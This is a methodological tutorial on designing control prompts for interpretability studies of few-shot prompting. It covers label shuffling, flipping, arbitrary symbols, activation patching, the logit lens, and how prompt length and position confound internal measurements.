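# Control prompts and demonstration sets in interpretability studies of few-shot prompting

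## Few-shot prompts, internal measurements and the purpose of a control

Few-shot prompting gives a language model a task by putting worked examples before the question. The examples are ordinary text that the model continues, and no retraining is involved. Interpretability researchers want to know what those examples do inside the network. They usually record numbers from the network at one point in the text, change the examples, and record the numbers again. However, it is hard to change only one property of the examples. Replacing one film review with another, for instance, also changes the prompt's length and vocabulary, and may change the number of positive and negative answers. The usual remedy is a control prompt, which keeps chosen properties of the few-shot prompt and removes the one under study.

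### The parts of a few-shot prompt

A small sentiment task will do as an example. Read row by row, from "Review:" to the label, this table gives the whole prompt.

| Part | Opening | Input | Separator | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Review: | A warm and funny film. | Sentiment: | positive |
| Demonstration 2 | Review: | The plot drags for two hours. | Sentiment: | negative |
| Demonstration 3 | Review: | The cast is a joy to watch. | Sentiment: | positive |
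| Demonstration 4 | Review: | I left before the end. | Sentiment: | negative |
| Query | Review: | I would gladly see it again. | Sentiment: | (the model answers here) |

A demonstration is one worked example, an input followed by its label. The demonstration set is these four demonstrations in this order, so reordering them makes a different set. The query is the final input, which the model must answer. The last row alone is a zero-shot prompt, and putting the demonstrations before it makes a few-shot prompt. The words "positive" and "negative" form the label space, regardless of which reviews they are paired with. The input-label mapping is the rule that assigns one word to praise and the other to complaint.

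*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same layout in general form. Each demonstration runs from input to separator token to label, and the query stops at its own separator. The separator token is the one just before the label, here the colon after "Sentiment". Researchers read the answer at the last colon because the next token should be a label. The same study found that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, encodes each input text better at the separator token than at the label. Changing the separator therefore changes the token where researchers take the measurement.

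### How the text becomes numbers

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which one Llama model splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$ is called a hidden state, written $h_i^{(l)}$.

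Each layer adds to that vector twice:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}) + \text{MLP}$$

The attention part collects information from other positions. It consists of many heads, each of which gives every position a set of non-negative weights, summing to one, over itself and the earlier positions. Some heads have a recognisable function. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes the result at each position separately.

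No position can use information from later ones, so changing demonstration 3 does not change the hidden states over demonstrations 1 and 2, apart from rounding differences. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, which is the reason *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives for examining that position.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A convenient summary for the sentiment prompt is the logit difference, $z_{\text{positive}} - z_{\text{negative}}$. A difference of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means "positive" is about 7.4 times as probable as "negative".

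### Five measurements

A token-level measurement is a number read from the model's internals at one token position. Representation shift compares the hidden states at the same functional position under two prompts:

$$\text{shift} = 1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

"Functional" means that researchers match positions by their role, because the last colon comes much later in a few-shot prompt than in a zero-shot one. A shift of 0 means that the vectors point the same way, and a shift of 1 means that they are at right angles. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, compared zero-shot with few-shot prompts on a news-classification task and found shifts from 0.109 to 0.610 across eleven transformers. The shift does not measure the direction of the change, so two models with equal shifts may have changed in unrelated ways.

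The share of attention on demonstrations adds up the weights that run from the final position $T$ to the demonstration tokens $D$, averaged over a chosen set of heads $H$:

$$A_D = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \sum_{j \in D} \alpha^{h}_{Tj}$$

The demonstrations make up roughly four fifths of the tokens in the sentiment prompt, so a head that spread its attention evenly would already give them about 0.8 of it. Ovcharov compared attention to the demonstrations with attention to the text to classify, using the last four layers, and found no relation between the demonstrations' share and the gain from including them (r = 0.02). A large share is very little evidence that the demonstrations help.

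Researchers can also use the logit lens to read answer scores before the last layer, by applying the unembedding early: $z^{(l)} = W_U h_T^{(l)}$, usually after the model's final normalisation step. A refinement, the tuned lens, first passes the state through a learned linear map. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), this gives better-calibrated predictions at intermediate layers. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which a philosophy student typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" into Llama-3.1-8B. The word "steward" ranked high at intermediate layers, but the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably for "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw a general conclusion from this, and a single prompt is too little evidence for one. The rankings are also hard to interpret, because a token that leads at layer 10 may be overtaken later, and the model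 may use information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

Probe accuracy answers a different question, namely whether some piece of information is present in the hidden state in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. The commonest probe is logistic regression,

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on some prompts and scores the probe on others. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave Qwen3 models a random walk over a grid whose nodes carried the names of fruit, then probed for which fruits were neighbours. They kept the query fixed and raised the number of demonstrations from 0 to 32. Probes fitted separately at each number did about equally well throughout. But a probe fitted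 on few-shot hidden states failed on the zero-shot states of the same query. Someone who had trained only one probe would have reported that information was missing, when it had moved to other directions in the vector. They also ran the probe on random numbers in place of hidden states, and its score fell to chance. That is a null comparison: the same analysis on material that lacks the variable under test, to show what the method yields by itself.

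The four measurements so far only observe. Activation patching intervenes: the researcher replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. It takes a clean prompt, which contains the information under study, a corrupted prompt, which lacks it, and a further run with the replacement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the patching effect of a component $e$ as

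$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $Y$ is the output score, such as a logit difference, $x$ the clean prompt, and $M_e$ the component's activation. Many studies patch the other way, from clean into corrupted, and the two directions can give different answers. A relative of patching extracts a vector from few-shot runs and puts it into a run without demonstrations. If the model then performs the task, the vector counts as a task vector, and a function vector is the kind built from attention-head outputs.

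### Noise and confounds

Running the sentiment prompt twice gives nearly the same numbers. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times each on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and tracked the ten likeliest next tokens. About 90 per cent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent, and roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The variation comes from rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the sum depends slightly on the order of addition, which changes with what else the processor is handling. These figures somewhat overstate the stability, because most of the tracked probabilities lay near zero, where the softmax suppresses small changes. The probabilities will vary more on a query for which the model rates "positive" and "negative" about equally likely.

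Whether a finding holds usually depends more on the choice of prompts than on this noise. The researcher could have drawn four other reviews, put them in another order, worded the template differently or asked about another film. A patching effect is an exact quantity for one fixed pair of prompts, but a random variable across pairs. Méloux and colleagues found that in gpt2-small, a small model from 2019, its standard deviation across pairs was often close to half its mean.

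The order of the demonstrations can by itself change a result considerably. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) repeated one patching measurement on Llama-2-7B under all 24 orders of the same four demonstrations. The mean was 98.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but the worst order gave 90.7. A study that used only one order might have reported that figure. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) crossed ten demonstration sets with ten orders and found average standard deviations in accuracy of 0.0225 from the choice of demonstrations and 0.0197 from their order. They measured answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about internals, but they give no reason to treat order as unimportant.

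Noise of this sort shrinks with more draws. A confound, a property that changes together with the one under study and could produce the same result, does not. Suppose a researcher measures some signed difference between two conditions, such as a change in logit difference, over $n$ independent draws. The average is

$$\bar{D}_n = \tau + \beta + \bar{\varepsilon}_n,$$

with $\tau$ the effect of interest, $\beta$ the contribution of the confound, and $\bar{\varepsilon}_n$ the leftover noise, whose typical size is $\sigma / \sqrt{n}$. A hundred draws cut the noise to a tenth and leave $\beta$ exactly where it was. Worse, they shrink the error bar around the wrong number. Length is the plainest case: Ovcharov's few-shot prompts ran to five to eight times the length of his zero-shot prompts, and no redrawing of demonstrations would have altered that.

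The same property, such as label balance, can be noise in one design and a confound in another. If both conditions draw their reviews at random, one set may have three positive labels and another only one, but these differences average out over many draws. If the study instead compares long reviews with short ones, and people who dislike a film tend to write more, the long condition will contain more negative labels on average, however many sets are drawn.

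Distances cannot be negative, so random variation in them does not average out to zero. Two few-shot prompts that differ only in their randomly chosen demonstrations will still show some representation shift. A study therefore needs a noise floor, which is the difference between two measurements of the same condition made with different random draws. A shift of 0.2 is large compared with a floor of 0.02, but it is little evidence of an effect if the floor is 0.19.

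Differences between prompt templates are hard to classify as either noise or a confound. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced the circuit, the set of internal connections that matters most for a task, in 1,000 differently phrased examples of subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. An average over both would describe a mechanism that neither kind of prompt uses. Méloux and colleagues found less variation when they paraphrased prompts, with an average overlap of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they did not paraphrase subject-verb agreement. It seems safest to report results for each template before pooling them.

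### What a change of demonstrations changes

The table lists nine properties of the sentiment prompt that a new demonstration set can change. The difficulties are in the last column.

| Property | In the sentiment prompt | A change that alters it | What tends to change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four short demonstrations | Longer reviews, or a fifth demonstration | Position of the query, vocabulary |
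| Position of the query | After four demonstrations | Any text added or cut before it | Length |
| Vocabulary | Everyday words about films | Restaurant reviews in place of film reviews | Length in tokens |
| Format | "Review:" and "Sentiment:" | An arrow in place of "Sentiment:" | Length, and the token where researchers read the answer |
| Label space | "positive", "negative" | "good", "bad" | Vocabulary, sometimes length |
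| Label frequency | Two of each | Three positive reviews and one negative | Vocabulary, since praise uses other words than complaint |
| Input-label mapping | Praise is positive, complaint negative | Labels assigned at random | Label frequency, unless the researcher fixes it |
| Order | Alternating, ending on a negative | Demonstration 1 moved to the end | The label nearest the query |
| Number of distinct inputs | Four | One review repeated four times | Vocabulary, length, label frequency |

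A control prompt is defined by both what it keeps and what it removes. The zero-shot prompt keeps only the query and its separator, so a difference between few-shot and zero-shot results could come from almost any row of the table. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) offered an early alternative, a series of prompts that each removed less. Random labels removed the mapping between inputs and labels but kept the inputs, the label space and the format. Random English words as labels also removed the label space. Another variant kept the label space and format but replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus. Those sentences have no correct label for the task, so this variant also removes the mapping. It should therefore be compared with the random-label prompt, because a comparison with the original prompt would mix the effects of changing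 the inputs and removing the mapping.

Patching also picks up only the difference between its two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that process which leader is named, but misses those that register that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one. Similarly, if the corrupted version of the sentiment prompt only swaps "positive" and "negative" among the demonstrations, components that respond only to the presence of those words will show no effect, even if the model depends heavily on those components.

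## Changing the labels to isolate the input-label mapping

A researcher can test whether a model uses the pairing of reviews with labels by changing only the labels. There are several ways to do this, and each removes something different. The table applies them to the sentiment prompt.

| Control | Labels on demonstrations 1 to 4 | What it keeps | What it removes or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | positive, negative, positive, negative | Everything | Nothing |
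| Random labels | negative, negative, positive, negative | Inputs, format, usually the label space | Part of the mapping, and label frequency |
| Shuffled labels | positive, positive, negative, negative | Inputs, format, label space, label frequency | Part of the mapping |
| Flipped labels | negative, positive, negative, positive | Inputs, format, label space, a consistent rule | The direction of the rule |
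| Arbitrary symbols | foo, bar, foo, bar | Inputs, format, label balance, a consistent rule | The meaning of the label words |
| One label throughout | negative, negative, negative, negative | Inputs, format | Any contrast between labels |
| No labels | (blank) | Inputs | Labels, pairing, part of the format |

Random and shuffled labels are easy to confuse. Random labels come from a separate coin toss for each review, while shuffling redistributes the prompt's existing two "positive" and two "negative" labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) describes the random labels of Min and colleagues as permutations, although they drew each label independently. With 16 demonstrations, as in their study, the difference hardly matters. With four demonstrations, 2 of the 16 equally likely label sequences give every review the same label, so one random-label prompt in eight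 has only one label and can behave very differently.

Flipping the labels also changes the last label before the query. The sentiment prompt ends on a negative review, so flipping puts "positive" right before the query, "I would gladly see it again." A model that only repeated the last label would get this query wrong with true labels and right with flipped ones, so it would look as if flipping the labels had not affected it.

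### What a shuffle leaves intact

There are six ways to distribute two positive and two negative labels over four reviews.

| Result of the shuffle | Number of assignments | Intact pairs | Correlation between label and true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Half right | 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Full flip | 1 | 0 of 4 | −1 |

On average, a shuffled prompt keeps two of its four pairs, since (1 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 2. But one of the six possible label assignments changes nothing, and another reverses every label, which teaches the opposite rule instead of removing the rule. Only the other four, which each keep two correct pairs, remove the correlation between the labels and the sentiment of the reviews. Even in these prompts, an attention head that looks up the most similar review may still find a correct label there.

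The share of intact pairs depends on the task. If label $c$ appears $n_c$ times among $k$ demonstrations, a review with that label keeps it with probability $n_c/k$. The expected share is therefore

$$E[s] = \sum_c \left(\frac{n_c}{k}\right)^2.$$

Shuffling the labels among three positive reviews and one negative leaves, on average, 62.5 per cent of the demonstrations with their correct label. With four equally frequent labels, the share is 25 per cent. If each of $k$ demonstrations has its own answer, as in translation, it is $1/k$. Shuffling is thus a much weaker intervention in a two-label task than in an open-ended one, and researchers comparing the two kinds of task can mistake this for a difference in how the model works.

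The share of demonstrations that keep their original label also varies a good deal from one shuffle to another. With $k$ demonstrations split equally between two labels, the standard deviation of this share is $1/(2\sqrt{k-1})$, or 29 percentage points with four demonstrations and 13 with sixteen.

The mixture distorts internal measurements. When the shuffle reproduces the original prompt, the representation shift between the two is zero, which lowers the average over all six assignments by a sixth. In a signed measurement such as the logit difference, the original and the full flip may cancel, so the average can resemble that of a prompt without a rule.

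A study should therefore report the share of input-label pairs left intact in each prompt, leave out shuffles that reproduce the original, and analyse full flips separately. The same steps apply when shuffled labels serve as the corrupted prompt in activation patching. The study should report the label counts too, because labelling all four reviews "negative" also keeps half of the pairs intact.

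### The random-label result and the replies

The random-label control goes back to Min and colleagues, who tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They used each model with two methods and counted the results as twelve models. In the direct method, the model scores each label given the input, while in the channel method it scores the input given each label. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, and they drew five sets of demonstrations from each of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. For the two largest models, they used six datasets and drew three sets from each. Replacing the true labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

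In a two-label task, random labels leave about half the pairs correct. To check whether these correct pairs explained their result, Min and colleagues lowered the share of correct labels to zero. In three of the four combinations of model and task type they examined, entirely wrong labels preserved 92 to 100 per cent of the gain from having demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10 per cent. Correct pairs therefore cannot explain most of their result.

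In the same study, drawing the random labels in proportion to the true label frequencies made the already small performance loss smaller, so part of that loss came from label frequency. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points under the direct method but by at most 2 under the channel method. Interpretability researchers who read the model's answer at the last colon are in effect using the direct method, so the direct figures are the relevant ones for them. However, under that method several of the models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, where wrong labels could do little to lower their performance.

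*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) took up this last problem. It fitted a straight line to performance against the percentage of correct labels,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s,$$

on 17 classification datasets, and called the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. With accuracy as the measure and the direct method, the average slope was 0.309, or about 0.3 points of accuracy for each percentage point of correct labels. In a two-label task, where random labels leave about half the pairs intact, that slope implies a loss of some 15 points. Individual datasets ranged from slightly negative slopes to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J lost as much as 80 points when all labels were wrong. Slopes below 0.1 occurred mainly where the model could hardly do the task at all. An average over datasets, such as the one in the original study, mixes these cases with the others.

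The same paper proposed a ratio that relates the loss from random labels to the total gain from demonstrations:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{true}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{true}} - y_{\text{zero-shot}}}.$$

If accuracy is 90 per cent with true labels, 75 with random labels and 60 without demonstrations, random labels remove 15 of the 30 points gained from demonstrations. The ratio is 0.5, so half of the gain depended on correct labels. The ratio is hard to interpret when the gain is small. In Krishna Kumar's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4 per cent on film reviews without demonstrations and 92.5 with eight, so a loss of only 2.1 points with random labels would give a ratio of 1. It is better to report the three accuracies alongside the ratio.

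Later work mostly supports the replies. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared default with flipped labels over 100 runs per setting. Flipping usually made performance significantly worse where the model had beaten guessing, though preferences from pre-training persisted. In *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024) corrupted labels, inputs and instructions separately in models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that models of 30 billion or more were more sensitive to the meaning of the prompt. The claim that random labels barely matter is best read as a result about certain models and datasets of 2022. A new study should use a task the model can solve, and measure how its label control affects accuracy before examining the model's internals.

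### Flipped labels and arbitrary symbols

Flipping every label makes the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in pre-training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that small models ignored flipped labels while large ones could follow them. It covered model families such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which are now several generations old.

Krishna Kumar repeated the test on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot learn the flipped rule. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label. No prediction can match both, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly, and it doesn't support the conclusion.

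The study's accuracy figures are more useful. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5 to 47.4 per cent. The study excluded answers that matched neither label, so the model's answers matched the flipped labels on the other 52.6 per cent. The model clearly did not ignore the flip, but it had not adopted the opposite rule either. It may have been close to undecided on every query, or it may have followed the demonstrations on some queries and the sentiment on others. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these possibilities, but the logit difference on each query could.

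There are two further reasons to doubt that the study found a limit. First, every prompt began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, which contradicted the flipped demonstrations. Second, the study stopped at eight flipped demonstrations, when the effect was still growing. One flipped demonstration lowered scores on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40. In tasks with three labels, there is also more than one way to flip them. Krishna Kumar rotated the three labels of the inference tasks, and on one task the model gave the true label in 58.9 per cent of cases, the rotated label in 27.0 per cent, and the third label in the remaining 14 per cent.

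Arbitrary symbols avoid the conflict with pre-training. The word "foo" doesn't suggest praise, so a model can only beat guessing by using the mapping in the prompt. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Rostami (2026) tested models with standard labels, shuffled labels and labels remapped to arbitrary words. These models take images as well as text, so the numbers may not carry over to text-only models, but the design does. As demonstrations were added, SmolVLM-2B's accuracy on photographs fell only from 0.80 to 0.73 with standard labels, but it stayed near the guessing rate of 0.25 with remapped ones (0.28 to 0.31). Its high accuracy with standard labels therefore doesn't show that it used the mapping.

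Results with remapped labels can depend on the number of demonstrations. Qwen2-VL-7B was still at 0.31 after two, but it reached 0.57 after four and 0.80 after sixteen. A researcher who used only two would have concluded that the model could not learn the mapping. Even with more demonstrations, failure is ambiguous, because the model must both infer the rule and answer with an unfamiliar word.

### One label throughout

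If all demonstrations have the same label, they provide no contrast for the model to learn from. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight demonstrations with the same label, then a query from the other class, such as a description of a dog after eight "cat" labels. Accuracy was 12 per cent or less in every model, compared with 51 to 86 per cent with balanced labels. Across three of the models and four tasks, the gap between the two conditions was 64 to 100 percentage points in all 12 model-task pairs.

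These numbers make the effect look larger than it is, because the score counts only queries whose correct answer is the missing label. A model that always outputs "cat" scores 0 on dogs and 100 on cats, which averages to 50. The result therefore shows how strongly the models repeat the label they have seen, but shows little about any further loss of ability. The comparison condition was also unstable for some models. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, averaged 51 per cent with a spread of 39 points.

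This also happens when the labels vary. Liu also spread five nonsense words over the eight demonstrations, and four models then assigned 42 to 67 per cent of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2 per cent to "dog". In a task with four animals, leaving "dog" out of the demonstrated labels lowered its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4. The effect seems to depend on whether the correct word appears among the demonstrated labels.

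When the labels are arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar", the logit difference between "positive" and "negative" compares two words to which the model assigns very low probability. The researcher should instead measure the logit difference between "foo" and "bar".

Liu then used the logit lens to see where in Llama-3.2-1B the correct answer is lost. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" outranked "cat" on nearly 100 per cent of the dog queries under both conditions. By layer 14 the share had dropped to 0 per cent with one label throughout and to 49 per cent with balanced labels. The paper argues from these results that the model first computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

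The drop to 0 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for balanced labels, is good evidence that the upper layers respond to the labels. The claim about the middle layers is weaker. Since the score counts only dog queries, a lens that favoured "dog" at those layers for every prompt would also give 100 per cent. Comparing the conditions does not rule this out, because both would share the bias. Reading cat queries at the same layers would show whether the model distinguishes the two animals there. About half of the fall also occurs with balanced labels, where there is no misleading label to cause it.

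Activation patching supports the claim about the labels' influence. Liu replaced the attention outputs at three layers of Pythia-1B with those from a matched run with correct labels, which restored 98.4 per cent of the lost probability of "dog". Patching any three layers might have restored some of it, so Liu tried all 560 combinations. They restored 18 per cent on average, and only one restored more than the original three layers.

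### The copy rate

Some of the damage from changed labels may come from a simple habit, repeating the label of the last demonstration. Liu found that one correct demonstration among eight raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent if it came last and had no effect if it came first. Rostami measures the habit with the copy rate,

$$r = \Pr(\hat{y}_q = y_K),$$

the share of queries on which the prediction $\hat{y}_q$ equals the label $y_K$ of the last demonstration. A researcher can compute it without knowing the correct answers.

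The right comparison is not zero. With four equally frequent classes, a model that answers every query correctly still matches the last label a quarter of the time, and with two classes half the time. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a single correctly labelled demonstration lowered accuracy on four classes of photographs from 0.94 to 0.43, and the copy rate was 0.83. Suppose the model copies on a fraction $c$ of queries and otherwise answers as it would have without demonstrations. Then

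$$r = c + \frac{1-c}{4}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.94\,(1-c) + \frac{c}{4}.$$

With one demonstration, a copy rate of 0.83 gives $c \approx 0.77$ and a predicted accuracy of 0.41, close to what Rostami observed, so copying explains nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

With more demonstrations, the copy rate settled at 0.35 to 0.42. This corresponds to $c$ between 0.13 and 0.23 and a predicted accuracy of 0.78 to 0.85, but the actual accuracy was 0.44 to 0.61. Rostami attributes the lost accuracy almost entirely to copying the most recent label, but by this calculation most of the loss with more demonstrations has some other cause. The model may be copying earlier labels, for example, which this copy rate does not measure.

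The last label in the sentiment prompt is always "negative", so copying it would look like a general preference for that answer. A study should vary which label comes last and compare the copy rate with one half. It should do this with both true and changed labels, because Qwen2-VL-2B copied from correct demonstrations.

### No labels

Deleting the labels is the most drastic of these controls. Min and colleagues found that demonstrations with random English words as labels worked better than demonstrations with no labels, which suggests that alternating inputs and labels helps by itself. But deletion also shortens the prompt and changes the query's position, so it is a poor way to isolate the labels' contribution.

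Attention knockout is a cleaner alternative that leaves the text unchanged and blocks every position from attending to the chosen tokens at every layer. *When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao et al., 2026) used both attention knockout and label shuffling on two models that take audio as well as text. Shuffling the labels left emotion recognition accuracy about the same, but blocking attention to them reduced it to nearly zero. Blocking attention to the demonstrations' audio did less harm. Shuffling alone might have suggested that the models made little use of the labels, when in fact they depended heavily on the label tokens, though apparently not on their pairing with the audio.

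Shuffling the labels did hurt speech transcription. Piao and colleagues attribute this to the open-ended label space, where the labels alone do not indicate what to answer. Shuffling also leaves fewer correct pairs in transcription than in classification, which may be part of the explanation. In their label-balanced demonstrations, a shuffled label is still correct about half the time for gender and a quarter of the time for the four emotions, but a transcript from another recording is much less likely to be correct.

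### Equal accuracy and unequal internals

Suppose the sentiment model answers equally well with true and with shuffled labels. It may still process the two prompts differently. Accuracy depends only on which label has the higher score, so logit differences of 5 and 1 both count as "positive", although the probabilities, if we consider only the two labels, are 99 and 73 per cent. The model may also reach the same answer in different ways, for instance by combining its prior knowledge with the demonstrations in one case and relying on prior knowledge alone in the other.

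Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, give a reason to look at more than one layer. They propose that a model first works out the answer (inference) and then expresses it in the demonstrated label words (verbalization). To test this, they ran one prompt with the labels "true" and "false" and another with the labels "cat" and "dog" and a different query. They chose pairs in which the first run produced "true" and the second produced "dog", the counterpart of "false". Then they copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

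In Gemma-7B the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the replacement | Usual output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | dog | The transferred state does not yet contain a usable answer |
| 18 to 20 | cat | The answer carries over, and later layers express it in the new labels |
| 21 to 27 | increasingly true | The state already contains the old label word |

The replacement at layers 18 to 20 produced the counterpart label in at least 70 per cent of cases for nearly all label pairs tested. Tao and colleagues found similar patterns in three other models with up to 70 billion parameters, and on sentiment and topic classification as well as inference tasks.

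The transferred state might contain only a description of the first query, which the later layers then classify. To test this, the researchers gave the first run a different task from the second, so that only the first run could supply the intended answer. The answer still carried over more often than chance in almost all settings, but less consistently, and the researchers regard this as weaker evidence. They also generally restricted the analysis to settings where accuracy exceeded 0.7, so the two-step account may not apply where the model performs poorly with unfamiliar labels.

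A prompt with "true" and one with "cat" can therefore share the same answer state in the middle layers and differ near the output. Shuffled labels keep the label words but change the evidence for the rule, so two prompts that end in the same word could well differ mainly in the middle layers. This is an inference, because Tao and colleagues changed the label words but kept the pairing consistent. A study could easily check it by comparing the hidden states under correct and shuffled labels at every layer, using only queries that the model answers correctly under both, so that any remaining difference could not come from a difference in accuracy.

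## Matching length and position

Removing the demonstrations shortens a prompt, while changing their labels keeps it about the same length. In the sentiment prompt, removing them moves the query from the end of a long text to the start of a very short one. A difference between few-shot and zero-shot measurements may therefore come from the number of tokens, regardless of their content.

### Why extra tokens change the measurements

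An attention head's weights sum to one, and the head computes them from a score $s_j$ for each token:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Each added token enlarges the sum in the denominator, so the weights on the existing tokens shrink. Suppose a zero-shot prompt has 20 tokens with equal scores, and a researcher puts 80 tokens of irrelevant text before it, each scoring 2 points lower. The original tokens keep

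$$\frac{20}{20 + 80e^{-2}} \approx 0.65$$

of the attention, and the irrelevant text gets the other 35 per cent. The head's output is a weighted average over the tokens, so about a third of it now comes from text that has nothing to do with the task. Later layers then start from this altered state.

The query's position can also matter. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a position-specific vector to each token's embedding, so moving the query changes its input to the first layer. Many newer models use rotary encoding, in which attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Moving the query later in the prompt leaves the distances within it unchanged, but puts it further from anything that precedes the demonstrations, such as a system prompt.

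Some measurements depend on length because of how they are calculated. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, compared honest answers with instructed lies using "residual rank". This measure stacks the hidden states of a prompt's tokens into a matrix and takes the sum of all but the eight largest singular values as a share of the sum of all of them. A prompt of eight tokens or fewer always scores zero, because its matrix has at most eight singular values. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, so Nyoma padded the honest ones with repeated "Note:" tokens. The padding alone raised the honest score from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap with the lies, which scored 0.238.

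Summing a feature's activation over a prompt's tokens tends to give longer prompts higher scores. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, initially used such sums to measure how adding a reminder to reason carefully changed a model's internal features. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a hidden state into many features, few of them active at once. They then repeated the analysis with averages and reached similar conclusions.

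The average still includes the reminder's own tokens. One reminder told the model to outline alternative explanations and weigh the evidence, and features for analytical reasoning rose most on that task. They could have risen merely because the prompt contained analytical language. Averaging only over tokens that follow the reminder and occur in both prompts would avoid this.

### Attention shares and an even spread

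If demonstrations make a prompt $r$ times as long, they account for $1 - 1/r$ of its tokens. At Ovcharov's ratios of five to eight, they would receive 80 to 88 per cent of the attention if it were spread evenly across tokens, so 50 per cent is well below an even share.

It helps to compare attention per token. If the demonstrations receive a share $A$, the average demonstration token gets

$$\frac{A}{(1-A)(r-1)}$$

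times as much attention as the average token elsewhere. For a share of 0.5, this is a quarter in the shorter prompts and a seventh in the longer ones.

Ovcharov reported shares between 0.319 and 0.721 for eleven transformers, all below the share that evenly spread attention would produce. In Mistral Nemo 12B, which Ovcharov singles out for giving the demonstrations the most attention, the average demonstration token received roughly 0.4 to 0.65 times as much attention as a token elsewhere. The shares count only attention to the demonstrations and the text to classify, so the even-spread figure should, if anything, be slightly higher than 80 to 88 per cent.

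A model may still use demonstrations that receive less attention than an even spread would give them. Many heads give much of their attention to the first token or to nearby tokens, so demonstrations in the middle of a prompt would get a low share even if they were useful. A better comparison is the share that unrelated text of the same length receives in the same position. If demonstrations receive 0.5 and unrelated text 0.3, the content of the demonstrations probably attracts attention, even though both shares are below the 0.8 expected from an even spread.

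### The random-text control

Ovcharov tested the common explanation that demonstrations sometimes make a model worse by pushing its hidden states away from the right answer. If so, a larger representation shift should go with a larger loss of accuracy. He used 12 open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and two tasks in Ukrainian, sorting 204 news texts by topic and 196 court decisions by outcome. Two models gave unusable answers, so comparisons with accuracy used the other ten. Demonstrations raised these ten models' accuracy by an average of 24 points for news but only 3.4 for court decisions.

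His control replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length. He measured the shift from the zero-shot state $h_{ZS}$ under both prompts and called the difference "content delta":

$$\Delta_{\text{cnt}} = \big[1 - \cos(h_{ZS}, h_{FS})\big] - \big[1 - \cos(h_{ZS}, h_{\text{rand}})\big].$$

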